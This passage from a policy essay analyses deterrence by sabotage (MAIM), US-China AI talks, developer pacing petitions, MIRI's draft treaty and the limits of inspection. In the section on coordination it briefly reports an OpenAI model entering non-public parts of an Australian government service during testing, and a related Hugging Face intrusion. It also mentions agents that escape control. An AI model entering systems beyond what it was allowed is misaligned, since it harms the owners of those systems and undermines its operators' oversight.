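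Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least calls for inspections. Their point about visibility is fair, but a policy of attacking on suspicion needs much better information than a policy of waiting or defending. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis finds the point about inspections circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but it cannot tell which projects are dangerous until it has inspections.

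METR's staff could only roughly estimate Anthropic's speed-up, even when working inside the company with its internal data. A foreign intelligence service relying on intercepted messages would probably know less. Arnold's objection therefore holds unless rivals accept inspection, which is hard to arrange between states that are planning to sabotage each other.

### Where is the red line?

AI research becomes automated gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. General progress makes this problem worse, because a model that writes better software for ordinary customers is also likely to be better at AI research, even if nobody trained it for that. Developers can also improve a finished model with new tools and further training, so a test of it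 may soon be out of date.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that using a huge fleet of AIs to design the next generation without human help would cross a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail to make the limits clear, early acts of sabotage would do so.

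Vague limits work for cyberattacks because effects such as power cuts are obvious. But the start of recursive self-improvement might look like ordinary laboratory work to outsiders. A company whose models already wrote most of its code could keep a few employees approving decisions and insist that its research was not fully autonomous.

Abecassis also argues that drawing the line at automated research would be too late, because the step to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Even so, a rival would have to detect the automated research, convince its leaders and carry out the attack within that time. A limit on the concentration of computing power, which MIRI's essay favors, would be easier to observe and would leave more time to respond, but it would also restrict a lot of harmless AI work.

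Another weakness of sabotage as a warning is that a covert attack can rarely both slow a project and send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends attacks that look like ordinary technical failures. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a bug learns nothing about anyone's red lines.

### How much would sabotage stop?

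Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if someone corrupts a training run, developers can restore the last good copy and lose only the work done since. Attacks on equipment may not be much more effective. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can replace destroyed data centres and may learn to spread training over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually let smaller sites do what only the largest can do now, so sabotage could at best delay progress.

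A state could also put its computers underground. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers or disloyal staff could still compromise it afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the extra expense would slow the state's research and that a refusal to stop fortifying would reveal hostile intentions. But a government might equally bury a data centre because it feared attack, as it would have good reason to under MAIM.

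Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the arrangement would be temporary, but hope it would last for some years, until states can agree on something that inspectors can verify. A delay is less useful against a larger lead. Sabotage that delays the leader by three months would wipe out most of a four-month lead, but a lead that short gives rivals little reason to attack. The same delay would change very little if the leader were two years ahead and accelerating, unless the attacker could repeat the sabotage many times.

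Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from RAND researchers. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The threat of sabotage deters only if it adds further punishment, which means escalating towards attacks on other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would choose less risky methods if rivals reserved their harshest sabotage for the riskiest ones. That is plausible where two methods are almost equally fast, but a recursion is attractive because it might be much faster than any other method.

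### Would anyone dare to attack?

A government that orders sabotage has to consider the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might well prefer some risk of American dominance to a risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the risk of retaliation to grow if AI improves cyber defence, because missiles could then be the only way to stop a rival.

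The two-year example shows that even a small risk of war can outweigh the benefit of sabotage. If sabotage prevents the shift in power, the declining state gets 0.5 next year instead of nothing. If sabotage has a 50% chance of success and the state loses 0.1 by attempting it, the expected gain is 0.15. If the attempt could also start a war in which the state would lose 5, a 3% chance of that war cancels the gain.

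Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a rival's aggressive bid for dominance. They expect international norms to shift as governments come to understand the stakes, and they think agreed steps of escalation would help each side judge the other's intentions. They also argue that states would be tempted to attack even without a doctrine. Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it had no hope of stopping a rival's project or stealing the result.

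History supports the prediction that states would spy on and covertly sabotage a rival's AI projects, but it also supports critics who doubt that they would attack openly. States spy on each other constantly, and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme did not start a war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb, and decided against it. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed great power to stop a technology. Theft and covert sabotage are therefore likely if leads grow, but a missile strike would require more certainty than spies are likely to provide. The danger is that a covert attack goes wrong, or that its victim mistakes it for the start of a larger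 one.

### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

Other countries would lose their reason to attack if the United States could convince them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it were able to. Patell and Guest ask how it could do so, and two difficulties recur in their answer. The first is that a penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today might mean little to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second is that the people who make the promise may lose office, or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

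Simply spending money to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount. It gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable. A promise works better if a state would lose something by breaking it, but in Patell and Guest's model the loss must be at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination is worth 10 to an aggressive state and it would lose 3 in reputation by breaking its promise, it will break the promise. American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

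Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several modest measures:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave
- giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action
- allowing fewer exemptions from oversight for secret weapons programmes that use AI
- appointing officials with a record of restraint, and keeping up regular talks.

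Other proposals are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. An aggressor would then have to overcome its victim and the host at the same time. Engineers might also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that automatically lock important American assets if the United States strikes first. Rivals would still need proof that no unrestricted weapons existed elsewhere, and each side would have an incentive to fool the sensors that detect an attack.

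Reassurance may not have to be perfect to prevent an attack, because a rival will already be unsure that it would be dominated. Suppose China considered American domination five times as bad as a preventive war. It would then attack only if it thought domination was more than 20% likely. If it saw a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first and a 90% chance that the United States would abuse it, the combined chance of domination would be 27%, and China would attack. If modest measures cut its estimate of the chance of abuse to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 15%, and it would hold back. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why even weak signals could matter.

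American policy moved the other way in 2026, when the Pentagon fought Anthropic's restrictions on domestic surveillance. A government that rejects those restrictions is unlikely to accept a model that refuses to help it overpower China. Talks and better oversight by Congress are more realistic, but a later government could undo them more easily.

Other RAND researchers want to make the lead less frightening rather than make the leader more trustworthy. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines mutual restraint with resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons whoever wins the race. In the two-year example, better defences might raise the declining state's chance next year from 0.1 to 0.4, which is just enough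 for peace. The state can improve its defences on its own, without having to trust anyone's promises.

### What players do in simulation games

Researchers have no real case to study, so they have used role-playing games. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as AI advances. Its developers based their conclusions on 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they found that a race usually develops, and that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader. The developers have become more concerned about this over time. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply increased tension and slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

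RAND runs two-hour exercises called Day After AGI, in which players advise the American president during a crisis. Girven counts 52 sessions, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have reached it. A separate report with the same title (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario about a robot insurgency.

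| Exercise | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Governments that were behind sometimes used force |
| RAND, Chinese AGI programme | 6 | Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response |
| RAND, robot insurgency | 4 | The response depended on whom players held responsible |
| Games that Abecassis describes | Not given | The United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI but never halted it |

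The RAND players disagreed mainly about what AGI would do. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while players more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues found that the players who favoured aggressive responses would have had to bypass the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes. These results fit the commitment problem well, since the players' beliefs about a lasting shift in power drove their choices.

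The games are weak evidence about how often such a crisis would end in violence. "Sometimes" could mean three of the 43 games or twenty. If nobody had chosen an attack in six runs, the true rate could still be as high as 39%. The results also depend on the designers, who decide how powerful advanced AI becomes and whether sabotage works. Players have less reason than a president to be patient or cautious, because they know that the game ends after two hours and that nobody dies if a gamble fails.

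RAND's players also represented only the American side, and China's moves were scripted, so the exercises cannot show how Beijing would react to an American lead. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI (CNAS, 2026). An exercise in which experts on Chinese policy played Beijing would test MAIM more directly, because the doctrine depends on each government reading the other's threats correctly.

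## Can developers and governments coordinate, and would that stabilise the competition?

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that the company had no evidence of access to patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack.

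Rivals can reduce that danger by warning each other about incidents. They can also share safety tests or access to models, or agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

| Form of coordination | What each side has to trust | What it can verify | How it can punish cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings | That the sender is honest and knows what its own models did | Little at first, more after examining the affected computers | Ignore later warnings |
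| Sharing tests and access | That the other side won't use what it learns to attack or to copy a model | Test results, by repeating the tests | End the exchange |
| Limiting development | That nobody is building a stronger model in secret | Large data centres well, research badly | Sanctions, sabotage or a return to racing |

A country whose AI agent has escaped usually wants the victim to know it was an accident, so agreements to warn each other need the least enforcement. Limits on development need the most, because each side may gain by breaking them while the other complies.

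Rivals can share tests more easily if they don't involve their secret models. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that China and the United States might begin with non-sensitive technical information. Both governments could, for example, run their own hacking tests on the same open-weight model and compare the results. The tests themselves are still worth protecting, because a developer that has seen one can train its next model to pass it.

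### What the developers are asking for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design their own successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause.

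The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). By 4 August it had more than 1,300. The seniority of some signatories matters more than the total, because Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety all have some influence over what their companies train. Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement in *STATEMENT* and went further than the signatories by calling for mandatory rules.

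Altman supports pacing too, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. He says he wants to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Many of the signatories worry about losing control of AI that builds better AI. These concerns call for different measures. Delaying a model's release gives hospitals and banks time to patch their software, but it doesn't stop the model from speeding up research inside the company. A developer could therefore keep a promise to delay releases while racing as hard as before.

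In January, Amodei and Hassabis both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. In September, Amodei also urged Washington to curb Chinese AI. His positions are compatible if he expects restrictions to lead China to negotiate, but Chinese officials can easily read the two together as a plan for China alone to slow down.

Elon Musk's record is a reason not to rely on public statements supporting a pause. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped, and that July he announced a new AI developer, xAI. Signing required no sacrifice, and the letter provided no way to verify that other laboratories had stopped.

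### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Some critics suspect that the developers want rules that protect them from smaller competitors. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that all the signatories they know are sincere, and suggests that fear lies behind some of the suspicion. That may be true, but sincere people can still write rules that favour their employers.

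The effect on competition depends on the rule. Compulsory tests that cost $20 million per model would barely affect OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. A ceiling on capability helps smaller companies at first, because they can catch up while the companies that have reached it must stop. After that, it may suit the largest companies, since they could keep selling their existing models without paying to develop more capable ones.

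Competition law exists partly to prevent agreements of this kind. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. AI developers would argue that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', made the product safer. That defence has failed before in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that an engineers' association could not justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

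Developers have a good reason to go to the government instead of making a private deal, because Congress can exempt an agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies some protection when they cooperate under official supervision, and the government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But that law is mostly meant to increase production. A pact to slow AI development would probably need its own exemption, with an end date and someone to check that the companies weren't also fixing prices.

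Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, objects to laboratories asking someone to stop them. He said in September that laboratories can slow down whenever they like, and that OpenAI's management was to blame for the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). But the experts Nolan interviewed say that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals.

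Both are partly right. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its place, but it could promise today to stop if named competitors do the same and let outsiders check. It would lose nothing by promising this if the competitors refused, and the promise would make the petition much easier to believe. Anthropic's published promises come close to this only when every competitor with such models can already show that it has contained catastrophic risk.

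### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have done more to warn each other about AI dangers than to agree on limits. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

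The White House calls the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while Beijing calls it an AI dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count. Bessent wanted the talks to cover AI agents that escape control and attacks by people who don't work for any state. These are sensible subjects to start with because neither government gains from such incidents.

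Trump's support was limited. On 29 September he said he did not want to govern the technology with Xi because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

In a more ambitious speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement doesn't mention testing.

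Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on AI chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left trade and technology disputes unresolved. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). In speeches that day, Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi asked for cooperation to keep the technology under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,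 2026).

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Still, nobody has defined "major" or "involved", and neither side can inspect the other's command system. An officer who has to approve 100 AI recommendations an hour is involved, but has only 36 seconds to assess each one.

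The governments have held at least one round of the dialogue, in September. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round due in November or let the leaders' conversation take its place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for that round. They had also not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what the side receiving one should do.

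### When does a warning help?

Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a government network and at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would claim an accident in 30% of deliberate attacks. The numbers are invented. The table shows how likely an attack looks to Beijing, depending on how often Washington reports real accidents.

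| | Washington reports 90% of accidents | Washington reports 40% of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing receives a warning | 25% | 43% |
| Beijing hears nothing | 88% | 54% |

A warning after an accident reassures Beijing only if such warnings are routine. But if they are routine, Beijing would be alarmed not to receive one, so forgetting to send one could make a crisis worse than if there were no warning channel.

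The US government can report only what it knows, and that may be the weakest part of the arrangement. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. During those days, the US government could not have told a foreign victim that an American company's model was responsible. Requiring developers to log what their agents do, search those logs quickly and tell their own government within hours may therefore improve the channel more than a better telephone line would.

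A Cold War agreement offers a model for the missing rule on when governments must contact each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but they did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. An equivalent rule for AI might cover any agent that enters another country's government network or its power, water or hospital systems without permission. Officials would also have to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

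### Slow down or stop?

Proposals to limit AI development differ on whether to slow it or stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that believes superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, wants to stop it. In November 2025, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a complete draft treaty that would begin with the United States and China and be open to other countries.

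The draft would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need inspectors' approval and monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup>. The draft would stop progress but let people go on using existing AI models.

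To enforce the ceiling, countries would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into registered sites that inspectors monitor. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen hidden chips would therefore need about five years to reach the ceiling, while 1,600 would need 18 days. The draft therefore sets a low limit, although this means registering the computers of many universities and ordinary companies.

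Counting training operations is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer of them. If the number required fell threefold every year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> from a little over four years earlier. If it fell sixfold every year, the gap would be about two and a half years. MIRI would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. This ban would drastically restrict science, but the treaty would eventually fail without it.

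In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, outlined a different approach, called Plan A, that would keep AI advancing at a controlled rate. A strong international agreement would end most of the racing and spread the most dangerous stretch of development over about ten years, with very heavy spending on safety and security. The outline describes what governments should aim for but doesn't specify most of the treaty's terms.

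Slow growth would be easier for governments to accept than a halt, because they would keep receiving new medicines, weapons and tax revenue from AI. Safety researchers would also have stronger models to study. But slow growth is harder to inspect. Any large training run violates a halt, whereas under slow growth inspectors have to decide whether a permitted run has produced a model that is slightly too capable, and the country that trained it can always argue that the model is within the limit.

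The choice also determines how an agreement treats a country that leaves. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the country must help inspectors ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. Even then, the other members could act against it, by force if nothing else worked. Because a country could leave but not resume development, the draft is much closer to MAIM than to an ordinary treaty. An agreement to advance slowly could work with a milder exit rule, since the remaining members would still have laboratories near the frontier and could speed up in response.

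### What can inspectors check?

The largest data centres are the easiest thing to verify. They cover a lot of ground, need as much power as a city and give off heat, so satellites can find them even if their owners refuse inspections. Chip sales also leave records, because few companies make the best chips.

Neither method works as well for small sites. A cluster of 1,600 H100s might draw two megawatts, no more than a large office building. If 1% of a stock of 5 million chips went missing, those 50,000 chips could together reach MIRI's ceiling in about 14 hours. They would need roughly 70 megawatts if kept in one place, which would give inspectors a fair chance of finding them, but they would be much harder to find if split into smaller groups.

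Seeing a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, because the same machines can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. Inspectors could read the operator's logs, if they trust them, or repeat a random part of a declared calculation and compare the results. Engineers have proposed chips that securely report their own use, but nobody has shown that these would resist tampering by a state that owns them and has years to take them apart.

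Research is even harder to detect, because a better training method may consist of a few pages of text and small experiments that look like ordinary work. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, protection for whistleblowers and espionage. An unreleased model is almost as hard to find, because it can be stored on a few disks. Outsiders cannot test it unless its owner lets them.

Evaluators who work inside the companies are the best current answer to this problem. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and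 Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication.

Evaluators like these could shorten the time a company can race in secret, which is one of Fudenberg and Koh's conditions for pacing to hold. They could notice an undeclared training run, or staff using a model far better than the one on sale. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators need the company's permission, so a company that decided to race could restrict their access first. Rivals would still learn something from the restriction if the evaluators were free to announce it.

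Imprecise measurement also makes agreements hard to verify. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. If Anthropic had promised to keep its acceleration below 1.5 times, METR could not have shown whether it had kept the promise. An agreement that evaluators can check would have to forbid something easier to observe, such as training runs above a certain size or experiments that AI agents start without a person's approval.

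Evaluators hired by American companies would not satisfy Beijing either. It would want its own inspectors, or at least inspectors from a country both sides trust, and they would learn valuable secrets about how the models work. Nuclear inspectors partly solve a similar problem with instruments that give only a yes or no answer. A similar instrument for AI might confirm that a run stayed below the ceiling without revealing the training method, but engineers would have to build it and convince both governments that it had no back door.

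### Would China comply?

The usual argument against any limit is that China would sign and then cheat. Chinese developers have used smuggled chips and fake accounts, and American officials accused Chinese hackers of resuming commercial theft within a few years of China's 2015 promise to renounce it. China also has a large state sector and no free press, so it could hide a project more easily than the United States could.

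Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt the United States. A week before the Shenzhen summit, a China Daily editorial criticised Washington for calling for AI cooperation while restricting technology exports, and warned against confrontation between blocs. After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds in its title that the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

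Arms control between hostile countries has worked when they could check on each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and destroyed a total of 2,692 missiles in four years. But the Soviet Union had also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Training runs in large data centres, like missiles, are easier to check than AI research, which is more like germ weapons work. The difficulty of checking research is a serious weakness of every plan described here.

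Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating. Suppose that a secret AI project takes two years, and that the cheating country gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it is discovered. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the project each year, it succeeds a quarter of the time and the country expects to gain 0.25. If the yearly chance is 80%, the project succeeds only 4% of the time and the country expects to lose about 2.5. But if the country thought success would bring control of the world, and valued that at 100, it would cheat even at 80%. Inspection therefore has to be more reliable when countries expect the next jump to be more decisive.

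China also has something to gain from a limit. It has much less computing power than the United States, so an agreement would stop American developers from using their largest advantage. The United States would therefore give up more by signing, and the doubt about compliance may apply to it as much as to China. Trump's remarks in September and November suggest that he would not sign one.

### How an agreement could make things worse

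A group of countries that coordinates without its main rival may frighten that rival. If the United States and its allies shared their best models, agreed on a safe pace and kept cutting off China's supply of chips, Chinese leaders would think the alliance meant to stay ahead permanently. Mythos produced a milder version of this reaction. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent it by having the United States and China lead together from the start and by letting other countries join and use the permitted AI. Countries that stayed out would still face export bans and possibly attack, so India or Brazil might reasonably call the arrangement a cartel run by two powers.

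A pause can also reward whoever cheats. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops for six months, while a hidden project carries on at full speed and ends up two months in front. If a lack of chips slowed the hidden project to a tenth of normal speed, it would make less than three weeks' progress in that time and would catch up only if the pause lasted 40 months. Restrictions on unregistered computers are therefore worth having even if inspectors miss some, because they extend how long a pause can safely last. Without them, a pause longer than the lead is safe only if the rival complies.

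The most dangerous moment may be the end of an agreement. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a two-year halt, each side would have four times as much computing power when the halt collapsed, along with two years of untried ideas. Each would know the other could immediately start a huge training run. The race that followed would be faster than the one they had stopped, and a leader with little time to think might also consider sabotage.

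One way to avoid this is to limit chip production as well as use, though chipmakers and the countries that host them would resist. Another is to let development continue slowly, as in Greenblatt's plan, so less unused capacity builds up. Keeping the chips in monitored sites also helps, since the other side would see a sprint begin.

MIRI's year of notice has the same purpose, but it works only if the departing country lets the inspectors stay. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to respond. If AI progress has sped up by the time a country expels its AI inspectors, its rivals might have only a few months.
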